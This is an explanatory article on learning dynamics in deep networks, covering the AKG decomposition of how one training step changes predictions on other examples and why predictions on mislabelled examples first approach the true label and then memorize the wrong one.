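# Learning dynamics as a way to interpret deep networks: zig-zag learning paths and the formation of compositional concepts

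## What does it mean to explain a network by how it learned?

A neural network's learning dynamics are the changes in its parameters, predictions or abilities from one training step to the next. Researchers who study them try to explain a network's behaviour by how training produced it. Most other work on interpretability, the effort to understand what networks learn and why they behave as they do, examines only the trained network.

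Two research programmes apply the idea in fine detail. Yi Ren, Danica Sutherland and colleagues track how training on one example changes a network's prediction on another. Hidenori Tanaka's group tracks how image-generating models learn concepts such as size and colour, and when the models become able to combine these concepts in ways that don't appear in the training data.

### One training step

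A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters. Take a network that sorts pictures of handwritten digits and, to keep the arithmetic short, suppose it knows only three classes: 0, 4 and 9. Someone has written a 4 with the top almost closed, so that it could pass for a 9. The network receives the pixels and produces one raw score for each class. These scores are the logits, written $z$. Say they are 0 for "0", 2 for "4" and 1 for "9". The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

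$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here that gives $q = (0.09, 0.67, 0.24)$, the network's predicted distribution for this image.

The training set pairs each image with a label. A one-hot label, $e_y$, puts all the probability on a single class, so for this image it should be $(0, 1, 0)$. That is a crude way to describe an ambiguous drawing. If 70 readers in 100 saw a 4 and the other 30 saw a 9, the true label distribution $p^*$ would be $(0, 0.7, 0.3)$, which no one-hot label can express. And if the person labelling the data typed "9" by mistake, $e_y$ would be $(0, 0, 1)$, and training would push the network towards an answer that most readers reject. (Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis, uses the letters the other way round, with $p$ for the prediction and $q^*$ for the truth.)

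A loss function measures how far the prediction is from the label. The usual choice for classification is cross-entropy. For a one-hot label, this is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the labelled class, $L = -\log q_y$. The loss is 0.41 with the label "4" and 1.41 with the mistaken label "9".

Training lowers the loss by small changes to the parameters. The gradient of the loss gives, for every parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. A gradient step moves all the parameters the opposite way:

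$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla_\theta L$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $t$ counts the steps, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the step size. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples, which is called stochastic gradient descent. Because the network uses the same parameters for every image, a step that raises the probability of "4" for this drawing also shifts the predictions for other drawings. The AKG decomposition, a formula that Ren and his colleagues derived, splits this side effect into parts that researchers can study separately.

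An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. With 60,000 images in batches of 100, an epoch takes 600 steps, and training commonly runs for many epochs. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved during training. A drawing's learning path is the sequence of predictions that the network gives for it as the network trains. We can obtain this path by feeding the drawing to a series of checkpoints and recording $q$ each time.

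A low training loss does not reveal how the network achieved it. The network may have memorized individual examples without using anything they have in common, or it may have found patterns that also hold for new images. Success on new images is called generalization. It is in-distribution when the new images are of the same kind as the training images, and out-of-distribution when they differ systematically. For example, suppose every 4 in the training set was in black ink and the test set contains 4s in blue. A network that relied on ink colour could do perfectly on new black 4s and fail on the blue ones.

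### Taking the network apart, or following its training

Researchers have several ways to analyze a trained digit classifier. They can fit a probe, a small classifier that tries to recover some property from the network's internal activity, such as whether the drawing contains a closed loop. They can also search for features, patterns of activity that correspond to something a person would recognize, and then for circuits, groups of connected features that together carry out a computation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey this field, called mechanistic interpretability, in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They follow its development from visualizations of single image filters, through probing studies between 2016 and 2019, to automated methods that by mid-2024 could extract features from models with billions of parameters. They also warn against reading too much into the presence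 of information. A probe may recover the loop from the network's activity even if the network doesn't use it.

*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the study of a trained network to the anatomy of a mature organism, and the study of training to embryology. The comparison is useful because trained networks, like adult bodies, contain structures that make little sense without their developmental history. Image classifiers, for example, often contain class-selective neurons, which respond strongly to one class and weakly to the rest. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, 2023) found that these neurons appear within the first few epochs and then recede quickly, though not completely. Removing single neurons showed that they mattered to the network in that early phase. Penalizing class selectivity early also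 damaged training, while adding the penalty late barely changed the final accuracy. A "4 neuron" found in the trained digit network may therefore be left over from early training and contribute little to recognizing 4s.

So the neurons in the finished classifier are mostly leftovers from training. Examining that classifier alone could have shown that it does not need them, but not that it once did. Why training needs them is unknown, though Ranadive speculates that they serve as rough, nearly linear shortcuts while the network is still close to linear.

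Following training can also show the order in which a network changes. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which argues that a science of AI must study training, collects several cases from language models. In one, the models' predictions first track how common each word is, then each pair of words, then each run of three. Order alone does not prove that an earlier change caused a later one, since two abilities may improve side by side. Researchers have to intervene to test for a cause. In another case from the paper, a language model suddenly developed an internal representation of syntax, and a jump in its grammatical ability followed. The experimenters shifted the timing of the internal change and confirmed that it caused the jump.

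Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for extracting features, find plausible-looking features even in untrained networks with random weights. Some of the structure that investigators find must therefore come from the data or the tool.

A claim about how networks learn needs evidence from many training runs, because findings can change with the random seed, which fixes the initial parameters and the order of the data. Biderman and colleagues want a theory that can predict a property of a model before training ends, then guide changes during training, and finally help to design training that produces the property reliably. They add that even these abilities would not be enough, because someone could fit a curve to past runs and forecast the next one without knowing what drives it. Many engineers reply that experiments and repairs after training work well enough. Biderman and colleagues accept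 that repairs are often necessary, but argue that these repairs give little guidance about where the next failure will come from.

### Predictions, rules and concepts

What to track during training depends on the question. For a mislabelled 4, the natural choice is the network's prediction on that one example. Its learning path is enough to show whether the network ever favoured "4" and when it switched to the false label.

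Other questions are about the rule that maps inputs to outputs. For example, a network might have to learn a two-letter name for each of four objects (a red circle, a red triangle, a blue circle and a blue triangle) under one of these two schemes.

| Object | Compositional names | Scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | ac | ac |
| Red triangle | ad | ad |
| Blue circle | bc | bd |
| Blue triangle | bd | bc |

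Both schemes give every object its own name. In the compositional scheme, the first letter always stands for the colour and the second for the shape. Someone who has learned the first three names can work out the fourth, because names for blue objects begin with b and names for triangles end in d. The same reasoning gives the wrong answer in the scrambled scheme, because c and d swap meanings when the object is blue. A mapping is compositional when it encodes each factor separately, so that the code for a new combination follows from the codes of its parts. As the number of objects grows, a compositional scheme needs increasingly fewer facts than an arbitrary one. For ten colours and ten shapes, it needs twenty facts instead of a hundred. Whether networks also learn the compositional scheme faster is a question about learning dynamics. Researchers can test this by training the same network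 on each scheme and comparing the loss curves.

A concept, such as colour or shape, is one of the factors that generate the data. For example, a model that draws pictures on request might train on red circles, red triangles and blue circles, while an experimenter tests it at each checkpoint by asking for a blue triangle. This combination is out-of-distribution because the model has seen blue and triangles, but never together. Scoring colour and shape separately can show that the model has, perhaps, mastered blue but still draws circles. A single right-or-wrong score would hide most of how the model's pictures change during training.

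### From fitting noise to a mechanics of learning

This work grew partly out of a question about memorization. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues reported that deep networks could fit pure noise, including randomly assigned labels, without needing much longer to train. This raised the possibility that networks merely memorize real data too. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) addressed that possibility by comparing how training unfolds on real data and on noise.

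In one experiment, a small network was trained for a single epoch 100 times, each time with new random parameters and a new order of the data, to measure how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. On real data, it classified many examples correctly in almost every run and others incorrectly in almost every run. When random noise replaced the images, error rates varied between examples about as much as they would by chance. Real images evidently share patterns that a network picks up early, and some images fit those patterns better than others.

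A second experiment is closer to the problem of bad labels. Arpit and colleagues corrupted between 20% and 80% of the training data, in some runs by assigning random labels, and tracked accuracy on the training set and on validation images, which the network never trains on. With random labels, validation accuracy peaked while training accuracy was still low, then fell as the network fit the false labels. The learned function also became more complicated. To measure this, they counted the validation images for which an imperceptible change to the pixels could flip the predicted class, and the count rose sharply once the network began to fit the false labels. They concluded that networks learn simple, shared patterns first and memorize afterwards.

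These were small networks trained on two standard image sets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). Arpit and colleagues never defined memorization formally; they treated it as whatever networks do when trained on noise. They also left open why networks find solutions that generalize when they can memorize. Because validation accuracy is an average, it can show that the network got better and then worse, but not how its prediction changed on any particular mislabelled image.

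Ren came to study single predictions through work on language. As a master's student, he studied simulated agents that invent a language, and he and his colleagues noticed that the agents learned compositional languages faster. They first tried to explain this with classical learning theory, which bounds a learner's error based on the richness of the functions available to it. Ren writes that it was hard to capture the experimental results with such theories. He then started with the smallest event in training, the effect of one update on one other example, and built up from there. He calls the resulting theory "physics-like", meaning that it is approximate, close to experiment, and more concerned with typical behaviour than with guarantees.

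*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) makes the same comparison with physics and proposes the name "learning mechanics" for a theory it argues is emerging. In an interview published by Imbue, an AI company that supported the research, Kunin explained that learning changes a model's parameters, so it is movement through the space of possible parameters, and physicists have studied movement for centuries. Researchers can study this movement in unusual detail because they wrote the update rule and can record every parameter and gradient. On this account, the obstacle is complexity, since billions of parameters interact with data that nobody knows how to characterize.

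Simon and colleagues want a theory that starts from the basic description of training and makes quantitative predictions that simple experiments can check. It should cover the training process, the internal representations and the final parameters together, and leave out enough detail to give insight. It should also be intuitive, be useful in practice and have explicit limits. As evidence that such a theory is feasible, they cite simplified networks whose training mathematicians can solve exactly (deep linear networks are the best-known case) and the simpler behaviour of networks as their width goes to infinity. They also cite simple empirical laws, such as the scaling laws that relate a model's loss to its size, data and computing budget; methods for choosing settings like the learning rate on a small model and carrying them over to a large one; and regularities that recur across very different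 networks.

They see this as complementary to mechanistic interpretability. In their analogy, interpretability is the biology of deep learning and learning mechanics is its physics. Interpretability researchers can say what a circuit means, but their work remains largely qualitative and rests on assumptions they seldom derive, such as the assumption that features correspond to directions in the network's internal activity, or that complex computations are built from simpler modules. A theory of training could establish when such assumptions hold and why a given circuit forms. In return, interpretability gives theorists concrete phenomena to explain.

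The case is partly a forecast, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge large gaps. Nobody has a general solvable model of deep networks that are nonlinear in both their data and their parameters. "Feature" has no agreed formal definition. Arpit and colleagues observed a bias toward simple functions in 2017, but theorists can still describe it precisely only in special settings. Simon and colleagues argue that partial theories already help, even if theorists understand only models much simpler than a modern language model. Their example is the transfer of learning rates from small models to large ones.

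They expect a theory suited to realistic networks to fail in many small, hand-built cases, and they accept this to keep the theory simple where it matters. Ren's group and Tanaka's group, which study single predictions and concepts, instead start with small, hand-built cases because every cause is visible there. They then need separate experiments to show that the same causes operate in larger networks.

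## How does learning one example change the prediction on another?

Suppose the digit classifier takes one gradient step on the ambiguous 4, and we want to know how that changes its prediction for another drawing, such as a 9. We could take the step and run the network on the 9 again, but that would only show the change for this pair of drawings, not explain it. In *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths*, Ren, Guo and Sutherland (2022) derived a formula, called the AKG decomposition, that approximates the change as a product of three factors.

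We train the network on one image, the updating example $x_u$, and watch its prediction for another, the observing example $x_o$. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) uses "learning dynamics" to mean how training on one example changes the prediction for another.

### Deriving the formula

Let the network have $d$ parameters and $V$ classes, and write $z(x)$ for its logits and $q(x)$ for its prediction on an image $x$.

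The derivation starts from a first-order Taylor expansion. When the input to a smooth function changes a little, the output changes by roughly the derivative times the change in the input. Here the input is the list of parameters $\theta$ and the output is the prediction for $x_o$:

$$q^{t+1}(x_o) - q^t(x_o) \approx \nabla_\theta q^t(x_o)\,(\theta^{t+1} - \theta^t)$$

The term $\nabla_\theta q^t(x_o)$ is a Jacobian, a table with $V$ rows and $d$ columns. Each entry is the rate at which one probability changes with one parameter.

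The parameters affect the probabilities only by way of the logits, so the chain rule splits this table in two:

$$\nabla_\theta q(x_o) = \nabla_z q(x_o)\,\nabla_\theta z(x_o)$$

The same is true of the loss on $x_u$, which gives the parameter change:

$$\theta^{t+1} - \theta^t = -\eta\,\big(\nabla_\theta z(x_u)\big)^\top \nabla_z L(x_u)$$

For cross-entropy with a one-hot label, $L = -z_y + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Its derivative with respect to $z_i$ is $q_i$, minus 1 if $i$ is the labelled class. As a vector, $\nabla_z L(x_u) = q(x_u) - e_{y_u}$. Substituting everything into the first line gives

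$$q^{t+1}(x_o) - q^t(x_o) \approx \eta\; A(x_o)\; K(x_o, x_u)\; \big(e_{y_u} - q(x_u)\big)$$

with

$$A(x_o) = \nabla_z q(x_o) = \mathrm{diag}(q) - q q^\top, \qquad K(x_o, x_u) = \nabla_\theta z(x_o)\,\big(\nabla_\theta z(x_u)\big)^\top$$

where the $q$ in $A$ is the prediction for $x_o$. The last factor is the gap between the target and the prediction, $G$. If the training target is a soft distribution instead of a one-hot label, it simply replaces $e_{y_u}$. Ren defines $G$ in his thesis as prediction minus target and puts a minus sign in front of the whole product, which comes to the same thing.

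$A$ and $K$ are both $V \times V$ matrices. If a network with a million parameters classifies ten digits, the joint effect of all its parameters therefore fits into a ten-by-ten table.

The expansion's omitted terms grow with $\eta^2$ and with the squared norm of $\nabla_\theta z(x_u)$. The gap between the predicted and target probabilities cannot make these terms arbitrarily large, because two probability vectors are never more than $\sqrt{2}$ apart. Engineers also commonly clip large gradients to keep training stable. The first-order part should therefore dominate for a single small step, although the omitted terms can matter over a long training run.

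### What each factor does

The gap $G$ determines what the network learns from an example and how hard that example pushes on its predictions. In the earlier example, the prediction for the ambiguous 4 was $(0.09, 0.67, 0.24)$ for the classes 0, 4 and 9. With the label "4", the gap is $(-0.09, 0.33, -0.24)$, a vector of length 0.42. With the mistaken label "9", it is $(-0.09, -0.67, 0.76)$, of length about 1. The false label pushes more than twice as hard as the true one because the prediction is further from it. Once the network fits a label, the gap closes and the example stops pushing.

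A different loss function changes only this factor. With squared error, $L = \lVert q - e_y \rVert^2$, the gradient with respect to the logits becomes $2A(x_u)(q - e_y)$, which is close to zero when the network is confidently wrong. (Ren's version multiplies each class only by its own $q_i(1-q_i)$. That keeps the diagonal of $A$ and drops the coupling between classes that softmax introduces.)

$K$ determines how strongly the push affects the other image's logits. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the dot product of two lists of $d$ numbers, one giving how strongly each parameter affects logit $i$ on $x_o$ and the other giving how strongly each affects logit $j$ on $x_u$. The entry for the "4" logit on both drawings is large and positive if the parameters that raise that logit on one drawing also raise it on the other, and zero if the logit depends on separate parameters for each drawing.

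A linear classifier makes this concrete. Let each logit be a weighted sum of the pixels, with separate weights for each class. Then

$$K(x_o, x_u) = (x_o \cdot x_u)\, I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Two drawings with ink in the same places influence each other strongly, and two with no ink in common have no influence on each other. This similarity is a fixed property of the images. In a deep network it also depends on the current parameters, so two drawings can become more or less similar as training goes on.

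$K$ is the empirical neural tangent kernel, or eNTK. Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced the neural tangent kernel in 2018 while studying extremely wide networks. If such a network has suitable initial parameters and a very small learning rate, $K$ hardly changes during training and hardly depends on the random starting point. "Empirical" means that we compute $K$ for a real network at its current parameters, where neither property is guaranteed.

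Finally, $A$ converts a push on the logits into a change in probabilities. Write $b = K(x_o, x_u)\,(e_{y_u} - q(x_u))$ for the push that arrives at $x_o$. Multiplying by $A$ gives

$$\Delta q_i \approx \eta\, q_i\,(b_i - \bar b), \qquad \bar b = \sum_j q_j b_j$$

A class gains probability only if its push exceeds the weighted average $\bar b$. Raising every logit by the same amount therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged. The changes in probability always sum to zero because the probabilities sum to one.

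$A$ also reduces changes to confident predictions. Its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, is $1 - \sum_i q_i^2$, which is 0.67 for a uniform prediction over three classes but only 0.04 for $(0.98, 0.01, 0.01)$. Ren and colleagues plotted the trace for individual examples in a synthetic dataset, and for most of them it fell during training as the predictions became more confident.

### A step small enough to check by hand

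Suppose an untrained network with three classes predicts $(1/3, 1/3, 1/3)$ for both images, and the updating example is labeled with the first class. Let $K$ be $k$ times the identity, as in the linear classifier, and let $\eta k = 0.1$.

The gap is $(2/3, -1/3, -1/3)$. Multiplying it by 0.1 gives the change in the logits of $x_o$, $(0.067, -0.033, -0.033)$. The weighted average of these changes is zero, so $A$ only multiplies each by 1/3. The change in the prediction is therefore $(0.022, -0.011, -0.011)$.

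The formula therefore gives the first class a probability of 0.3556 after the step. Applying softmax to the new logits gives the exact value, 0.3559. If we double $\eta k$ to 0.2, the error rises about fourfold, from 0.0004 to 0.0014, as we would expect from a neglected term that grows with $\eta^2$. In this example the logit change is exact, so the whole error comes from the curvature of softmax. In a deep network the logits are also curved functions of the parameters, which adds more error.

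Ren's thesis tracks log-probabilities instead of probabilities. That changes only $A$:

$$\log q^{t+1}(x_o) - \log q^t(x_o) \approx \eta\,\big(I - \mathbf{1}q^\top\big)\,K(x_o, x_u)\,\big(e_{y_u} - q(x_u)\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The new matrix still subtracts the weighted average $\bar b$ from each push but no longer multiplies by $q_i$. Ren describes this as self-stabilizing because when a push favours classes to which the network already assigns high probability, $\bar b$ is large and the subtraction removes much of the effect.

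The two forms can make the same step look quite different. Suppose the network is already almost sure that $x_o$ belongs to the second class, with $q = (0.01, 0.98, 0.01)$, and it receives the same push as before. The probability of the first class rises by only 0.001, compared with 0.022 from the uniform prediction, but its logarithm rises by 0.099, compared with 0.067. A large change in log-probability can therefore have very little effect on which class the network picks.

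Logarithms are more convenient when each output has a tiny probability, as in language models. These models produce text in small units called tokens, one at a time. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on language models that refuse harmless requests, applies the log form to the first token of a response.

### What happens to a 9 when the network learns a 4

Ren tested this on all ten MNIST digits. He updated a network once on an image of a 4, using a large learning rate to make the changes visible, and compared its predictions before and after. The update raised the probability of "4" for that same image and barely changed the prediction for a 0. For a 9, it also raised the probability of "4", not "9".

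The step on the 4 made the network a little worse at recognizing the 9, as we would expect from the decomposition. The gap sets the direction of the push, which is toward "4" whichever image we observe, and $K$ makes the push stronger on the 9 than on the 0. Ren notes that the similarity measured by $K$ usually agrees with human perception, although it comes entirely from the network's gradients. Because he deliberately used a large step, the demonstration supports the direction and order of the effects but doesn't test the formula's numerical accuracy.

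Ren and colleagues also compared $K$ with cosine similarity, a simpler measure of how similar two inputs are. On synthetic data, before any training, they ranked the training inputs by their cosine similarity to an observing example and found a clear trend in the trace of $K$. In the appendix, they write that the trace is larger for less similar inputs, but they argue the opposite in the rest of the paper, so this is probably a wording error.

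Over thousands of training steps, these small influences can build up into a pattern only if the same pairs of images keep affecting each other. Ren therefore makes an assumption that the formula does not require, which is that the relative influence of $x_u$ on different observing examples stays fairly stable during training. This is weaker than assuming a constant $K$, since all the entries of $K$ may grow or shrink as long as their ranking stays roughly the same.

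To check the assumption, Ren tracked the average size of $K$ between pairs of digits over roughly 1,000 epochs, using the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). The first 30 or so epochs were messy. After that, the overall size of $K$ still changed a lot, but the ranking of digits by how strongly a given digit influenced them stayed relatively stable. It was easy to recognize similar pairs, such as 4 and 9 or 5 and 8, and dissimilar ones, such as 6 and 7 or 2 and 5.

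Because the ranking is stable, similar digits keep influencing each other at each step, and the pairs become visible in the network's predictions. Ren calls this the pairing effect. It need not be symmetric, since learning 4s may affect 9s more than the reverse. $K$ cannot cause this asymmetry, because swapping the two images only transposes the matrix, which leaves its Frobenius norm unchanged. Ren attributes the asymmetry to $A$ and $G$, which differ between the images.

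The pairing effect fades as training approaches convergence. The formula accounts for this too, since the gaps on the 4s close as the network learns them, while the 9s' own labels keep pushing the probability of "4" back down.

The evidence for stability is weakest in those first 30 epochs, when the network is changing fastest. The Frobenius norm also doesn't show whether an influence helps or harms, because squaring removes the signs. In a related project led by Shangmin Guo, Ren and others used $K$ to sort pairs of training examples into three kinds. Interchangeable pairs carry nearly the same information, so one of the two examples is redundant. Orthogonal pairs hardly affect each other. In contradictory pairs, learning either example lowers the network's confidence on the other. Contradictory and interchangeable pairs could both have a large norm, so the full matrix is needed to tell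 which way a prediction will move.

### Predictions as objects under force

Ren compares the decomposition to the force analysis of classical mechanics. The gap is the source of the force, $K$ and $A$ shape it on the way, and it finally acts on the prediction for $x_o$. This adds nothing to the calculation for a single step. It becomes useful when many examples act at once, because to first order their influences add up, like forces on an object. Over one epoch in which the network visits every training example once,

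$$\Delta q(x_o) \approx \eta\, A(x_o)\Big[K(x_o, x_o)\big(e_{y_o} - q(x_o)\big) + \sum_{u \neq o} K(x_o, x_u)\big(e_{y_u} - q(x_u)\big)\Big]$$

if we ignore how $A$ and $K$ change during the epoch. The first term in the brackets is the force from the example's own label, and the sum is the force from all the others.

In the three-class network with uniform predictions, if $x_o$ has two equally similar neighbours, one labelled with the first class and the other with the second, their gaps add up to $(1/3, 1/3, -2/3)$. The neighbours partly cancel each other's effect on the first two classes, but both lower the prediction for the third. For a mislabelled image, the force from the neighbours and the force from the image's own label point in different directions, and Ren explains the zig-zag path by the changing balance between them.

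Ren acknowledges that the analogy has limits. In Newton's mechanics, a force changes an object's velocity, and the object keeps moving after the force stops. In the formula, a prediction moves only while a force acts on it. The forces also act in as many dimensions as there are classes.

Many networks train with optimizers that do carry information over from earlier steps. Adam, for example, keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them to scale the change to each parameter. The derivation assumed plain gradient descent, so it does not directly cover Adam. Ren suggests that the momentum in such optimizers might supply the missing inertia, but he leaves this to future work. He also lists the role of $A$ and the directional effects within $K$ as largely unexplored.

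### How this differs from influence functions

Influence functions were already a well-known tool for connecting predictions to training examples. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them from statistics to modern machine learning in 2017. An influence function estimates how the final model's prediction would change if one training example had counted for slightly more or less, or had been left out. It uses the second derivatives of the training loss to estimate what the final parameters would have been without that example, so the model does not have to be retrained.

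The AKG decomposition describes what an actual training step does to the network at that moment, without the hypothetical retraining that influence functions rely on. The two methods can disagree about the same example. A step on a 4 early in training may noticeably raise the probability of "4" on some 9, and later steps on 9s may cancel the increase completely. Removing that 4 from the training set might then leave the final prediction for the 9 almost unchanged, even though the step did affect it at the time. Influence functions are better for finding which training images are responsible for an error in a finished classifier, but explaining why the network passed through a certain error during training requires the step-by-step account.

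A researcher can also measure influence directly, without either approximation. *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* (2024) did this with a small network that had learned to classify pictures of clothing. The experimenters trained it further on single MNIST digits, some clean and some with added noise, and compared the results. They had listed properties that a sensible learner's influence should have, including that noise in an example should have no influence, and they found violations. Direct measurement captures the effects that a first-order formula drops, but it does not separate the influence into similarity, gap and normalization.

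Ren regards his framework as a local extension of Koh and Liang's and believes that the two are "inherently identical under mild assumptions", but his thesis does not prove this. A proof would have to track how later steps amplify or cancel the effect of each earlier step through the end of training, whereas the decomposition handles one step at a time.

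## Why do predictions on mislabelled examples approach the truth and then leave it?

Early in training, a network often predicts the correct label for a mislabelled image, then later switches to the wrong one. Ren and colleagues tracked this change in individual examples. To tell whether a prediction was moving towards the truth, they needed each example's true label distribution $p^*$. Ordinary datasets don't provide it, so they built one where they could calculate it.

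### Data with a known truth

Each synthetic example is a list of 30 numbers and belongs to one of three classes. Every class has a centre, and Ren and colleagues picked each coordinate of each centre at random from $-\delta$, 0 and $\delta$. To make an example, they chose a class at random and added Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to its centre. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an example at $x$ came from class $k$:

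$$p^*_k(x) = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad s_k = -\frac{\lVert x - \mu_k \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the centre of class $k$. (The paper's formula omits class $k$ from the sum in the denominator, which must be a slip, because the probabilities would not add up to one.) An example close to one centre almost certainly came from that class. For an example halfway between two centres and far from the third, the probability is split evenly between the two.

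Because of the noise, some examples land closer to another class's centre than to their own, so their labels look wrong even though no one mislabelled them. The main experiment used $\sigma = 2$ and a small network with three hidden layers of 128 units. It had 100,000 examples, 5,000 for training and the rest for validation and testing.

A prediction over three classes can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents complete certainty in one class, and the centre represents the uniform prediction $(1/3, 1/3, 1/3)$. Each prediction's position is the average of the three corners, weighted by its probabilities. An example's learning path is the sequence of points given by its prediction after every training step.

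### Easy, medium and hard examples

Ren and colleagues defined the base difficulty of an example as the distance between its training label and the truth:

$$\lVert e_y - p^*(x) \rVert_2$$

Ren squares this distance in his thesis, which leaves the order of the examples unchanged. The network plays no part in the definition.

Base difficulty can be large because the example is ambiguous, so that no one-hot label is close to $p^*$, or because the example is fairly clear but has an unlucky or wrong label. The ambiguous 4 from earlier, with $p^* = (0, 0.7, 0.3)$, has a base difficulty of 0.42 with the label "4" and 0.99 with the label "9". If all three classes are equally likely, the base difficulty is 0.82 whatever the label. A perfectly clear example with a wrong label has the maximum, 1.41. With three classes, any value above 0.82 means that some other class was more likely than the label.

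The learning paths differed with base difficulty. Two easy examples went quickly to the corner of their label. A medium one drifted a little towards $p^*$ but still took a fairly direct route. A hard one took the zig-zag path, first approaching $p^*$ and then veering off to end at its label.

The same pattern appears across the training set. Most predictions were far from $p^*$ at initialization but close to it at the early-stopping point, the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy. By the end of training, the network had nearly memorized its labels, so each prediction's distance from $p^*$ was almost equal to the example's base difficulty. Training to the end therefore did little harm to predictions for easy examples but undid much of the progress on hard ones.

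To check that they had not simply picked striking examples, Ren and colleagues defined a zig-zag score. It adds up the probability that each class receives over the whole of training,

$$Q_i = \sum_t q_i^t(x),$$

and takes the largest total among the classes other than the label. In four versions of the synthetic data, examples with higher base difficulty tended to have higher scores.

Paths with different shapes can have the same score. Suppose an image of a cat is labelled "dog", and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 for 30 epochs and 0.05 for the next 70. Its score is $24 + 3.5 = 27.5$. An image whose probability of "cat" stayed at 0.275 for all 100 epochs would get the same score, even though its path never turns. The correlation shows that hard examples spend more of training with probability on another class. The evidence that their paths turn comes from the plots.

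### Two forces on one prediction

In the AKG decomposition, a training example's prediction changes through updates on the example itself and on other examples, mainly its neighbours (inputs that the network treats as similar). The example's own updates pull the prediction towards its given label, $e_y$. Ren and colleagues argue that similar inputs should have similar true label distributions. If so, the neighbours' labels average out to roughly the example's true distribution, $p^*$, and their updates pull the prediction towards it.

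At the start of training, predictions are nearly uniform, so every example has a large gap between its label and its prediction. A few neighbours are then enough to outweigh a mislabelled example's own label. As the network fits the neighbours, their gaps close and their influence on the mislabelled example fades. The mislabelled example still has a large gap because its prediction has moved towards the truth and away from its label.

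Take a cat image with the label "dog" in a network that knows cats, dogs and horses. Let the image's similarity to itself be 1, and give it nine correctly labelled cat neighbours, each with similarity 0.3. All predictions start at $(1/3, 1/3, 1/3)$, so every gap on the labelled class is $2/3$. The neighbours pull towards "cat" with

$$9 \times 0.3 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 1.8,$$

and the image's own label pulls towards "dog" with $1 \times 2/3 \approx 0.67$.

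Later in training, the labels and similarities are the same, but the network has nearly fitted the neighbours, and their gap is 0.05. The mislabelled image has a gap of 0.9, because the network gives "dog" a probability of only 0.1. The neighbours' total pull is now $9 \times 0.3 \times 0.05 = 0.135$ and the label's pull is 0.9, so the path turns towards "dog".

These figures include only each side's upward pull on one class, but each side also lowers the logits of the other classes. With those effects included, the logits for cat, dog and horse first change in the proportions $(1.47, -0.23, -1.23)$. If the later prediction for the image is $(0.85, 0.10, 0.05)$, they change in the proportions $(-0.72, 0.83, -0.12)$. Both times, the direction is the same as in the simpler calculation.

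The second leg of the path can be slow, because the normalization factor $A$ shrinks changes to confident predictions.

Arpit and colleagues observed that accuracy on new images falls during memorization, and the same arithmetic may explain why. If a validation image of a cat has similarity 0.3 to each of the ten training images, then in the later stage the nine correctly labelled images pull its prediction towards "cat" by 0.135 in total, while the mislabelled one pulls it towards "dog" by $0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.27$.

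Two observations on the synthetic data support the explanation. Ren plotted the two contributions separately for one hard example, and the other examples' updates dominated early while the example's own label dominated later. Ren and colleagues also trained a network on $p^*$ instead of one-hot labels. Its predictions moved towards the truth and stayed there, as expected if the one-hot label pulls them away. Deleting an example's neighbours and checking whether its prediction still moves towards the truth at first would test the influence of the other examples just as directly.

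Ren and colleagues expect the basic pattern to hold if the similarities do not change too often during training, but note that such changes could produce more complicated paths.

### A proof for a linear classifier

After finishing their work, Ren and colleagues learned of an earlier result on almost the same problem. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) proved that even a linear classifier first learns the true labels and then memorizes the false ones.

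Their data form two Gaussian clusters in $d$ dimensions, centred at $v$ and $-v$, where $v$ has length one. Each of the $n$ examples has a label $\varepsilon$, which is $+1$ or $-1$. With probability $\Delta$, a coin flip replaces the true label, so a fraction of about $\Delta/2$ of the labels are wrong. The classifier predicts the sign of $\theta \cdot x$, where $\theta$ has one parameter for each dimension. It is trained by gradient descent on the whole dataset at once.

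The theorem requires $\sigma$ to be small enough and $d/n$ to lie between $1 - \Delta/2$ and 1. With 1,000 examples and $\Delta = 0.4$, about 200 labels are wrong and $d$ must be between 800 and 1,000. The conclusions hold with a probability that approaches one as $n$ and $d$ grow together. Early in training, the classifier's accuracy on the mislabelled examples, measured against their true labels, rises from about 50% to above 99.99%. Meanwhile, the gaps on correctly labelled examples shrink on average, and those on mislabelled examples grow. If training continues indefinitely, the classifier memorizes every false label.

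The reason is visible in the direction of a gradient step:

$$-\nabla L = \frac{1}{2n} \sum_i x_i \big(\varepsilon_i - \tanh(\theta \cdot x_i)\big)$$

The bracket is the gap for example $i$. At the start the $\tanh$ terms are small, so the step is roughly half the average of $\varepsilon_i x_i$. That average has a component of about $1 - \Delta$ along $v$, so the step turns the classifier towards the correct separator. As the gaps on the correctly labelled examples shrink, the mislabelled examples account for more of the gradient, which begins to point in directions orthogonal to $v$. When there are nearly as many dimensions as examples, there are enough of these directions to separate the examples perfectly by their noisy labels.

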